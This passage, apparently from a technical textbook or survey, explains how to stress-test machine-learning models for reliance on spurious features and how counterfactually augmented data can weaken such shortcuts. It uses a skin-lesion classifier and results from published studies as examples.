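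Another risk is a value of Z that the training data never contained. A model trained on pictures with violet ink or no ink may have learned to ignore violet ink but still react to green ink. The definition of counterfactual invariance covers every possible colour, but the training data can only show how the model handles violet. New combinations cause the same difficulty. If no benign mole in the training data had ink, the data could not show how a model should treat a benign mole with ink. The training data must also cover the core features. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that a developer with few training sources cannot verify the conditions that would be sufficient for generalisation.

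The causal graph may be wrong. Suppose the developer assumes that selection depends only on ink and diagnosis, but a specialist clinic receives every lesion with an irregular border and only a quarter of those with smooth borders. Half of the benign moles at that clinic then have irregular borders, instead of a fifth, so the relationship between border and diagnosis differs from that in training. The recorded labels may also contain errors, and Anthis and Veitch found no straightforward conditions under which the best invariant predictor on such data is also the best for the true labels.

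Kühne and colleagues saw the effect of a wrong graph in a real device, a tunnel in which sensors measure light from a controllable source. Published information about the device's causal structure suggested a graph in which only the source's colour settings were safe for a predictor to use. Statistical tests contradicted that graph, perhaps because background light affected several sensors at once. Following the graph and using only the colour settings did not make the predictor easy to manipulate, but it gave a higher error than also using two other sensors.

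Finally, Z may carry real information about the label. Suppose that a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of another, and that the groups are the same size and otherwise alike. The best invariant predictor gives everyone a 20% risk, which is ten percentage points too low for the first group and too high for the second. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that requiring invariance in such cases raises the lowest achievable cross-entropy by I(Z; Y | U), the information that Z gives about the label once the other underlying factors, U, are known. The proof assumes that U is independent of Z and that the input and Z together determine U. If the difference in risk is the same wherever the model is used, invariance increases the loss everywhere without making the model more robust, though fairness may still be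 a reason to require it.

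## Building a stress-test suite and reading its results

The guarantees for an invariant predictor apply only if the model is invariant, which held-out accuracy can't confirm. A stress test checks the required invariance directly. D'Amour and colleagues treat this requirement as a contract, an explicit statement of the model's expected behavior that specific inputs could prove false.

"The model should ignore ink" is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify which images and inks it covers or how much change counts as a failure. A testable version might read: "Drawing a violet ring around a lesion, without covering its border, does not change the predicted label and changes the predicted probability by at most 0.05, for at least 99% of lesions at our clinics." The developer should choose these numbers before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to pick a tolerance that the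 model already meets.

Experts can supply other kinds of requirements. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, 2025) asked clinicians how features of a prostate cancer patient should affect predicted survival. Clinicians expect that a later cancer stage, with all else equal, never raises predicted survival. A neural network and a set of decision trees trained on the same data both broke this rule, in different ways. The check used predictions averaged over patients, so a model could pass it and still break the rule for some individuals.

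### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test.

A stratified test divides ordinary test data into groups by some feature and computes the accuracy in each group. Dividing the images in the worked example by ink and diagnosis gives four groups, and the natural metric is the lowest of their accuracies. The test needs no new images, but the groups that matter most are often small. For example, only about 50 of every 1,000 held-out images show benign moles with ink.

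A shifted test measures average accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Developers can alter every test image, for instance by blurring it, or collect new images with another camera. They usually compare the result with the held-out accuracy.

A contrastive test compares the model's outputs on matched versions of the same input, such as one lesion with and without ink. If the edit should make no difference, the usual metric is the flip rate:

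flip rate = (number of inputs whose predicted label changes) / (number of inputs tested)

This calculation doesn't use the true labels, so a developer can run the test on unlabelled pictures. The table applies all three kinds to the worked example. It also includes a predictor that always outputs "benign" and a test that changes the border instead of the ink.

| Test | Follows ink (Z) | Follows border | Always "benign" |
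|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Stratified: accuracy in the worst group | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Shifted: accuracy where ink agrees with the label 10% of the time | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Contrastive: flip rate when only the ink changes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Contrastive: share of labels that change when only the border changes | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The flip rate doesn't measure changes in confidence. If ink matched the label only 70% of the time in training, a well-fitted model would always predict the label that the border indicates, and its flip rate would be 0%. Yet it would give a lesion with an irregular border a 90% chance of melanoma with ink and 63% without. A developer who needs the probabilities should also report their average change.

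### CheckList and contrast sets

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applies a practice from software engineering, testing what a program does without looking at its code, to language software. Its method, CheckList, arranges tests in a grid, with capabilities such as handling negation or names as rows and types of test as columns. The simplest type is a set of short labelled examples, such as "The food is not poor", which a sentiment model should not call negative.

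An invariance test edits an input in a way that should not change the model's prediction. For example, replacing "San Jose" with "Denver" in a tweet to an airline should not affect the tweet's sentiment. Google's commercial model failed 20.8% of such tests in late 2019. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, so the share of tests in which the label changed at all may have been higher.

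A directional test makes an edit that should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. When Ribeiro and colleagues added negative phrases like this one, the sentiment score from Google's model rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

A structured grid also helps people think of tests. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who had a list of capabilities and a tool for filling in sentence templates found an average of 6.2 bugs they considered worth investigating, compared with 2.2 for those who worked unaided.

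Contrast sets test whether a model responds to changes that matter to the correct answer. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to existing test items, usually so that the correct answer changed. One item pairs two photographs with a true statement that one of them shows two chow dogs facing each other. Changing "two" to "three" makes the statement false. The main metric, consistency, is the share of sets in which the model answers the original and every edited version correctly.

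On that task, a model with 76.4% accuracy on the original test set scored 61.1% on the edited items and had a consistency of 30.1%. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. People scored 94.3% on a sample of the original reviews and 93.9% on a sample of the edited ones, so the edits had not simply made the task harder. Consistency is harder to interpret than accuracy because a single error fails a whole set. The photograph task had about two edited items per set, and independent errors at the accuracies above would give a consistency of about 27%, so the observed 30.1% mostly reflects the lower accuracy on edited items.

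### Pairing invariance with sensitivity

The constant predictor in the table passes every invariance test because it never changes its answer. Training can produce such a model, as happened when Veitch and colleagues penalised a language classifier so strongly for depending on Z that it gave every input the same label. Each invariance test therefore needs a matching sensitivity test, in which a core feature changes and the prediction should change too. For example, a developer who draws ink on 300 lesions might also find pairs of pictures that differ in the lesion's border but not in the ink. A test of whether users' opinions sway a language model needs some items where the opinion is correct, so that a model can't pass by always disagreeing.

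The developer also has to decide what counts as a response. In the worked example, the model that uses both features raises its probability of melanoma from 3% to 31% when an unmarked lesion's border changes from smooth to irregular. For a lesion marked with ink, the same change raises the probability from 69% to 97%. The model passes a directional test that requires a higher probability but fails one that requires a different label.

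Testing both kinds of change together can reveal a pattern that an average would hide. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering model statements such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time when the woman was the doctor, but wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time when the man was. Judged by its average error rate of about 46%, the model would seem to be guessing, but it usually picked the man.

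Sensitivity tests are harder to write than invariance tests. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing language models that grade other models' answers, includes edits that preserve an answer's quality and edits that make it worse. Switching the language model that wrote the edits changed the measured flip rates by an average of 0.5 percentage points, but it changed the rate at which the graders detected worse answers by 7.5 points. A low detection rate may therefore mean the damage was too slight to notice, so people should check a sample of the edits meant to make answers worse.

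### Counting failures

Suppose a model passes all 300 ink tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.0099, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, zero failures in n tests gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n. The limit matters most for rare failures, since a model that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests.

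The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases the developer cares about. If the 300 pictures show 30 lesions with ten ink drawings each, and a lesion's ten tests always pass or fail together, there are only 30 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. Templates can also produce tests that are not independent. In the CheckList study, participants with the template tool produced an average of 198 cases per test, but many of these would have been near copies of one sentence.

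A language model's output can also vary when the input stays the same, so a developer should run unedited inputs twice and compare the share of judgements that flip with the share that flip after edits. In one test in *MAWILE*, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, changed 0.3% to 0.4% of its judgements on unedited repeats and 13.8% to 16.0% after edits that preserved the meaning. Random variation could explain very few of the changes after edits.

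Flip rate and loss of accuracy measure different things. An edit can turn a right answer into a wrong one, a wrong answer into a right one, or one wrong answer into another. The flip rate counts all three, but the loss of accuracy is the share of the first minus the share of the second. In a hospital where ink and diagnosis are unrelated, reversing the ink on every picture would flip all the ink predictor's labels and leave its accuracy at 50%. The difference is less extreme in real models. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two small language models both changed about 19.5% of their answers after one kind of edit, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8.

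Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, offer a measure that separates difficult items from unstable answers. They score each answer 1 if correct and 0 if not, for every item under every edit, and split the variance of these scores:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

Brittleness is the second term divided by the total. Suppose a developer shows each lesion in the worked example once with ink and once without. The ink predictor gets exactly one version of each lesion right, so all of its variance is within items and its brittleness is 100%. The border predictor gets both versions right for 80% of lesions and both wrong for the rest, so its brittleness is 0%. The constant predictor's brittleness is also 0%, and the measure doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another.

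### Same training, different stress-test results

A stress-test result applies to one trained model, and retraining with the same data and code can change it. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On held-out photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the held-out photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

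The average and the spread need different remedies. All 50 copies lost most of their accuracy, and even a copy two standard deviations above the average would score only about 25%, so choosing a better seed can't solve the problem. The spread shows how much the training procedure left undetermined. A larger classifier, pretrained on far more images, was more accurate on pixelated images and varied less, with 55.5% accuracy and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the researchers altered the contrast instead, its standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary held-out images. More data had raised its accuracy, but the copies still differed in how they handled altered contrast.

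The researchers also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their random starting values for the final stage of training. The researchers tested them on 3,712 ordinary held-out images and on 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a healthy one. AUC varied more among the copies on the new camera. Small test sets produce more variation by chance, but a statistical test that allowed for this gave a p-value of 0.007. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies) on each of the four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one.

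A similar experiment used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury. Hospitals usually take blood in the morning and order extra tests for patients they are concerned about, so the timing and choice of tests reflect hospital routine as well as the patient's condition. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, five seeds for each of three network designs, with held-out scores between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100. They then shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between models. After these changes, two models that differed only in their seed changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times.

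This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than an ink test would give, because kidney function varies during the day and the removed tests contain some medical information. But a preliminary model trained without the time of day matched the original model's held-out performance, so at least that part of the dependence on routine seems to have been underspecified.

Developers should test the exact model they plan to use and test it again after retraining. They can also train several copies and keep the one with the best stress-test result, but that result will overstate how well it performs. Testing the chosen copy on a fresh set of items avoids this bias.

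### What a pass leaves open

The 1% limit from 300 passed tests applies only to the kind of edit the developer sampled. If every test used a violet ring, the result does not cover green ink, a ruler or a sticker. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power", because experts can't label every possible variation of an item. Similarly, Ribeiro and colleagues write that when the commercial sentiment models correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral, this showed only that the models were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

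A suite can test more conditions by varying both the type and the strength of its edits. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses seven families of tests, including rewording, typing errors, layout changes and conflicting instructions, each at five levels of severity. An edit meant to preserve meaning enters the suite only if it keeps the original numbers and the correct answer and passes a further check for its family. The method then grades the edit by how much it actually changed the text, since the program that writes the edits may make a milder or stronger change than requested.

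Passing a stress test for one attribute is weak evidence of passing tests for others. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had held-out accuracies between 83.4% and 84.4%, but their performance on one stress test was usually only weakly related to their performance on another, unless both tests targeted the same weakness. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found a comparable pattern in GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. All four recognised urgent cases equally well despite distracting wording, but under emotional wording GPT-5's score on the study's main measure fell by 39%, the largest fall among the four.

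A low flip rate also doesn't guarantee accuracy after a distribution shift. The border predictor passes every ink test, but its accuracy drops to 67.5% at the clinic with the blurry camera. Conversely, a model can fail every invariance test and be accurate in use, as the ink predictor would be wherever ink still predicted the label.

A test loses much of its value if training used the same edits. Suppose a developer adds ink to training images with a program that always draws a thin violet circle. The model may learn to ignore thin violet circles but still react to a doctor's uneven pen marks, and a test that uses the same program would not reveal that reaction. Gardner and colleagues keep contrast sets out of training for a similar reason, since the edits could introduce new patterns for a model to exploit. The developer could reserve some ink colours and shapes for testing, or photograph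 real lesions before and after a doctor marks them. The test lesions should also be absent from the training data.

### Stress tests of recent language models

In clinical triage, the patient's choice of words should matter less than the symptoms. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 6,232 scenarios from 1,954 cases. Some versions swapped or removed the patient's gender, after a filter had excluded cases where gender was medically relevant. Others made the patient's language more colourful or more uncertain. Five language models decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted, which reduces random variation.

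Ten physicians judged a large sample of the same scenarios, and no physician saw two versions of one case. Their majority answer to the unedited version served as the correct one. On unedited cases, GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate and the physicians were 90.5% accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the patient used colourful language. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, lost 15.9 points.

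Some rewrites may have changed the medical picture, in which case a different answer could be right. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the edit. Averaged over the four kinds of edit, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. Selecting cases this way partly explains the physicians' stability, so comparing them with the models is not quite fair. The models' losses are more informative because the majority medical opinion had not changed in these cases. But the researchers acknowledge that two versions can lead to the same yes-or-no answer without being medically equivalent. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

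Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on broader and more trivial changes. They edited six multiple-choice benchmarks by adding typing errors, extra spaces or irrelevant phrases, or by paraphrasing the text. A language model and human experts checked samples of the edits and judged that 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer. For each kind of edit, the researchers recorded the largest drop in accuracy caused by any version, averaged over the benchmarks.

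| Kind of edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to words or spacing, such as typing errors | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Characters added before or after the question | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Added context, such as emotional phrases | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 points | 5.7 points |

These figures are the worst cases for each kind of edit, so a typical edit does less harm. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and each model answered only once, so the figures include some random variation. A language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer, so Claude's small loss there may not carry over to human rewording. Asking Claude to reason step by step raised its accuracy but made it only slightly more stable, with its average loss under the most damaging word-level edits falling from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

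Newer models still change their answers under small edits. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) tested four models that answer questions about images, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 15 slightly altered versions of each input. All four changed some answers, often on the same inputs. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 41 inputs, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, also changed its answer on 31 of them. A developer could therefore use a cheap model to find promising test items for an expensive one. The failure rate on those items would overstate the rate on ordinary inputs, so the developer would still need a random sample to estimate the ordinary rate.

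## Training on edits that change the label

A stress test can show that a model relies on Z, but fixing the model takes different training data or a different training objective. One way to change the data is to edit the core features, as experts do to test items when they build contrast sets. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) did this to training examples in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked crowd workers to rewrite texts so that a different label applied, then trained models on the original and rewritten texts.

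Workers who revised film reviews were told to make the text fit the new label, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker turned a complaint about a sports film into praise by changing "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. A revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

Because of the third instruction, nobody has to name Z. A linear classifier trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as one of the strongest signs of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so each horror review gained a copy that was still about a horror film but had the opposite label. In the combined data, the word no longer helped to predict the rating. The same happens to any irrelevant attribute that the workers leave alone, including those the developer has never thought of.

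### Why the link disappears

Suppose an editor makes a second version of each of the 1,000 pictures in the worked example. It shows the lesion as it would have looked with the opposite diagnosis, with the same ink or lack of ink. The 450 inked melanomas gain 450 inked benign copies, and the 50 inked benign moles gain 50 inked melanoma copies. The combined set then has 500 inked lesions of each kind. If the edited lesions have realistic borders, irregular in 80% of the melanomas and 20% of the benign moles, these are the counts:

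| Border (core feature) | Ink (Z) | Melanomas | Benign moles | Share that are melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Yes | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Irregular | No | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Smooth | Yes | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Smooth | No | 100 | 400 | 20% |

Plain training on these 2,000 pictures produces the border predictor. This is the best invariant predictor, so the guarantees for causally compatible distributions apply to it. Changing every label also makes the two classes equally common, so if only 10% of the original lesions had been melanomas, the developer would have to correct the model's probabilities before using it.

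The result depends on realistic edits. If an editor instead gave every new melanoma an irregular border and every new benign mole a smooth one, ink would still be equally common in both classes. But a lesion with an irregular border would have a 98% chance of being a melanoma if it had ink and 84% if it didn't. This is because the benign moles with irregular borders would all be among the 100 original ones, 90 of which have no ink. A model trained on this set would predict the label from the border, but its confidence would still depend on the ink.

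Edits can also leave traces that let a model tell edited pictures from originals. The model can then keep using the ink, treating it as a sign of melanoma in originals and of a benign mole in edited copies. In use, every picture is an original, so the model would again treat ink as a sign of melanoma. Kaushik and colleagues tested whether BERT Base, a language model from 2018, could tell original text from revised text. It did so 77.3% of the time for film reviews, so those edits left detectable traces. For pairs of sentences, it did about as well as always guessing the larger class.

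### The language-inference results

The sentence pairs came from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Workers revised about 1,670 pairs to fit each of the two other labels, once by changing only the premise and once by changing only the hypothesis. The four revisions of each pair brought the total to about 8,300 pairs. The table gives the accuracy of BERT Base after fine-tuning on this set and on two sets of unedited pairs.

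| Training pairs | Original test pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses | All revised pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% | 67.1% |
| 8,300 unedited | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| 500,000 unedited | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% | 64.3% |

With the same number of training pairs, training on the edits lowered scores by 4.3 points on original test pairs and raised them by 11.7 on revised ones. The amount of data cannot explain this gain, but familiarity with this kind of revision might explain part of it, because the workers who revised the test pairs followed the same instructions as those who revised the training pairs.

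The model trained with edits compares less favourably with the one trained on 500,000 pairs than the last column suggests. Its lead of 2.8 points on 1,600 test pairs could be due to chance. That figure combines a lead of 10.3 points on revised premises with a deficit of 4.7 on revised hypotheses. On original pairs, the model trained with edits was 16.9 points behind.

The gain on revised premises is large because the people who wrote the original hypotheses left clues in them, such as using "nobody" in contradictions, so a model can often predict the label without using the premise. A smaller network, trained on only the hypotheses from the 500,000 pairs, got 69.0% of the original test pairs right. It got only 15.4% right when the premises were revised, well below chance, because the label changes while the hypothesis stays the same. The network's accuracy on the original test pairs was 60.2%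 after training on 8,300 unedited pairs and 44.0% after training on the augmented set of the same size.

Training on a few thousand edits therefore weakened one known shortcut more than training on half a million unedited pairs did. This supports adding edits to a large dataset, but not replacing the dataset with them. The researchers tried the combination on film reviews. After training on 19,000 unedited reviews, BERT scored 93.2% on original reviews and 88.3% on revised ones. Adding 1,700 revised reviews to the training data raised the score on revised reviews to 93.9% and left the score on original reviews unchanged.

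### Does the benefit carry over to unedited data?

Many developers care more about accuracy on new sources of data than on edited test items. In early work on reviews, BERT trained on original and revised film reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of unedited film reviews. It also did better on Yelp reviews and tweets.

Language inference gave a different result. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the same 8,300 augmented pairs. They tested it on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with sentences from ten other kinds of text. The model did no better than models trained on 8,300 unedited pairs. It did beat a model trained on only the 1,700 original pairs, so the edits helped, but no more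 than the same number of new pairs would have. If editing a pair takes as long as writing one, a developer has no obvious reason to pay for edits rather than new pairs.

Minimal edits repeat most of the original text, so they add little variety. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 different four-word sequences in the augmented set and 60,200 in an unedited set of the same size. They also used an existing test set that adds the words "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis, which doesn't change the answer. On this set, the model trained with edits did worse than the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone.

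### Edits that touch only some core features

Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation for these disappointing results in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose melanomas also tend to have uneven colouring, and the editor redraws only the border. Each lesion's colouring then appears once with each label, just as its ink does. Neither colour nor ink predicts the label in the combined data, so the model learns to ignore both, even though colour is a core feature.

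Whether this is worse than using all three features depends on how informative the border is. Joshi and He study this with a linear model. Let y be +1 for melanoma and −1 for benign, and let each feature equal its strength times y, plus independent noise with variance 1. The strengths are b for the border, c for the colour and 1 for the ink, with b² + c² = 1, so that the two core features together are as informative as the ink.

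Least-squares training gives zero weight to any feature whose link to the label the edits have broken. The weight of every other feature is its strength divided by 1 plus the sum of the squared strengths of all the features still linked to the label. Without edits, the divisor is 1 + b² + c² + 1 = 3.

| Training data | Weight on border | Weight on colour | Weight on ink | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
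| Unedited | b/3 | c/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Border and colour both edited | b/2 | c/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the border edited | b/(1 + b²) | 0 | 0 | (1 − b²)/(2(1 + b²)) |

The error is the average squared difference, at a clinic where ink is unrelated to the diagnosis, between a model's output and that of the model trained on complete edits. For the model trained without edits, the weight on ink contributes 1/9 to the error, and giving the core features too little weight contributes 1/18.

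Training without edits gives an error of 1/6. Editing only the border raises the error to 1/3 if the border is weak (b² = 0.2) and lowers it to 1/18 if the border is strong (b² = 0.8). The errors with and without editing are equal at b² = 1/2. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, about 0.77, because their calculation omits the correlation between the edited and unedited core features, both of which depend on the label. Correcting this doesn't change their conclusion that editing a minor core feature can be worse than editing nothing.

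The threshold also depends on the shift. If the link between ink and diagnosis reverses at the new clinic instead of disappearing, the unedited model's error rises to 7/18, while the other model's error stays the same because it ignores ink. Editing only the border is then better whenever b² is above 1/8. Incomplete edits are therefore easier to justify when the developer expects a severe shift.

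Joshi and He looked for the same effect in real text. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original sentence pairs and 700 edits of a single kind. When the edits only inserted words, the model scored 79.3% on insertions but 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation. A model trained on 1,400 unedited pairs scored 69.3% on the negation edits. That test had only 80 items, and other combinations showed smaller losses or none. Training on edits that replaced whole phrases carried over better to other kinds, perhaps because those edits included many smaller changes. With the total held at 1,400 pairs, accuracy on MNLI rose as the training set included more kinds of edit. The full range of edits helped on MNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 training pairs. Beyond that, unedited pairs did better, probably because they kept adding variety while the edits repeated the same few patterns.

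Joshi and He also found a likely reason for the negation problem. In the original pairs, hypotheses with a negation word were already mostly contradictions, and the edits strengthened this pattern. Adding "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another. The method breaks the link between the label and an attribute only if the editors leave that attribute unchanged, but here they used negation to change the label.

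### Do editors change the right words?

The method also assumes that the words people change are core features. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) had tested this in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, a year before Joshi and He's analysis. They took the original film reviews, replaced either the words that editors had changed or all the other words with random ones, and trained classifiers on the results. If the edited words are the core features, replacing them should hurt performance on data from a new source much more than replacing the rest, which might even help by hiding spurious clues.

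| Words replaced in training | Linear classifier, film reviews | Linear classifier, Yelp reviews | BERT, film reviews | BERT, Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the editors changed | −11 points | −28.7 points | −18.4 points | −31.4 points |
| All the others | −10 points | +1.5 points | −16.1 points | −13.6 points |

The results support the assumption. On film reviews, the two kinds of damage hurt performance about equally, but on Yelp reviews, losing the edited words hurt it far more. This pattern did not appear when the researchers used a network's attention scores to choose the words instead, so the human choices contained information that the attention scores missed.

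However, BERT lost 13.6 points on Yelp reviews when noise replaced the unedited words. Some of that loss may come from training on garbled text, but some of the unedited words probably helped convey the reviewer's opinion. This is consistent with Joshi and He's argument that editors can edit some core features and leave others untouched.

### More varied and better-checked edits

All of these experiments are dated, since they used models that are small by current standards and edits that people wrote by hand. Automatic editing was a poor substitute at the time. In the 2020 study, BERT scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews after training with human edits, 80.0% with extra unedited reviews, and between 61.8% and 78.4% with edits from four programs that rewrote reviews in the opposite tone.

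With better language models available, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) dropped the rule that edits must be minimal. Its method extracts the subjects of a sentence, such as "movie" and "plot devices", and a language model tuned to write only praise or only criticism then writes a new sentence containing them. On most tests with data from new sources, training on these looser edits gave better sentiment classifiers than training on human edits. Human edits were still better on test items that people had edited, where the training and test edits resembled each other.

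Another response was to change the training objective. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *PairCFR* that an original and its edited copy differ only in the edited words, so the usual loss rewards a model for relying on those words. They add a contrastive loss, which makes the model's internal representations more similar for examples with the same label and less similar for examples with different labels. Most examples with different labels also differ in their unedited words, so this loss encourages the model to use those words too.

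They retested the 2019 data with training sets of equal size. RoBERTa scored 70.4% on one half of MNLI both with and without human edits in its training data, matching Huang and colleagues' result. On the negation test, the edits lowered its accuracy from 52.5% to 45.8%. The contrastive loss raised its scores to 71.8% on the MNLI half and 55.2% on the negation test.

Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of edits per original. When trained on 8,300 pairs in all, with four edits per original, the T5 model averaged 64.5% on five tests outside its training data, compared with 61.2% when trained on 20,000 unedited pairs. Nearly all of this lead came from a test of reliance on word overlap, where the model scored 67.1% with the edits and 52.9% without them. The lead was at most 1.5 points on the other four tests, so the edits corrected one weakness more than they improved the model overall.

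Recent work uses language models to check edits as well as to write them. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) first searched a language-inference dataset for phrases that nearly determined the label. For example, every hypothesis with "nobody is" was a contradiction. A language model then rewrote the premise to change the label, and both that model and one from another company had to approve the result. The hypothesis had to stay the same, so the edits could not strengthen the link between negation and contradiction. Across the new pairs and their originals, half of the hypotheses with "nobody is" were contradictions.

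A small classifier got both members of a pair right 63.5% of the time before this training and 81.0% afterwards. Fine-tuning on only the new pairs and their originals lowered its accuracy on ordinary test data from 89.4% to 84.1%, but mixing in an equal number of other original pairs kept it at 88.4%. The test pairs came from the same editing process and targeted the same kinds of phrase, so the gain may not extend to other shortcuts.

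Checking the edits seems to help. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) deals with opinions about particular aspects of a product, such as its price. It reports that accuracy on edited test pairs rose from 62.8% to 68.7% with edits from a simple prompt, and to 74.6% with edits that had passed a validation step. Accuracy on ordinary test data rose slightly, from 87.2% to 88.4%.

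Even good edits are limited by the examples they start from. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) compares edited medical images with images that a model generated from scratch. The edited images were of higher quality, but when few labelled images were available, they were less varied, and the images generated from scratch led to better classifiers.

### Letting the model find the words to edit

Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, try to do without human editors or a list of suspicious phrases. Their data include beer reviews with separate ratings for smell, taste and appearance. Good beers tend to score well on everything, so a model meant to predict the smell rating may rely on comments about taste. The procedure has four steps:

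1. Train a model that picks one sentence from each review and predicts the rating from that sentence alone.
2. Replace the chosen sentence with one that the model chose from a review with the opposite rating, and change the label to match.
3. Train a new model on the original and edited reviews.
4. Return to step 2 with the new model, and stop when its choices settle down.

The first model makes many mistakes. But if it picks the smell sentence often enough, the edits weaken the label's link with taste more than its link with smell. The next model then makes fewer mistakes and produces better edits. In a simplified setting with two yes-or-no signals, Plyler and Chi prove that when the error rate starts below a threshold, it falls to the level it would have if the spurious signal were uninformative. If it starts above the threshold, the process converges on the spurious signal instead.

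For smell, the share of the model's chosen sentences that human annotators had also marked as relevant rose from 56.0% to 77.8% after one round and 93.6% at the end. For hotel cleanliness, it barely changed, from 55.8% to 56.0%. These figures measure whether the model selects relevant sentences, and Plyler and Chi did not test its accuracy under a distribution shift.

The method assumes that the core feature is the strongest signal in the data, which isn't true of the worked example. Ink agrees with the label 90% of the time and the border only 80%, so the first model would rely mainly on ink. The procedure would then change the ink along with the label and leave the border alone. After one round, the border would be unrelated to the label, and the next model would rely on ink even more. A developer who knows that ink is irrelevant can prevent this by excluding it from the features the procedure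 can select.

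## Editing the irrelevant attribute, in training and at prediction time

Label-changing edits can weaken a shortcut that nobody has named. A developer who can name Z can more directly edit Z and keep the label. In the worked example, an editor copies each of the 1,000 pictures and reverses the ink in the copy, removing it from marked lesions and adding it to unmarked ones. The 450 inked melanomas gain 450 unmarked copies, and the 50 unmarked melanomas gain 50 inked copies. After the same edits to the benign moles, half of the pictures of each kind have ink.

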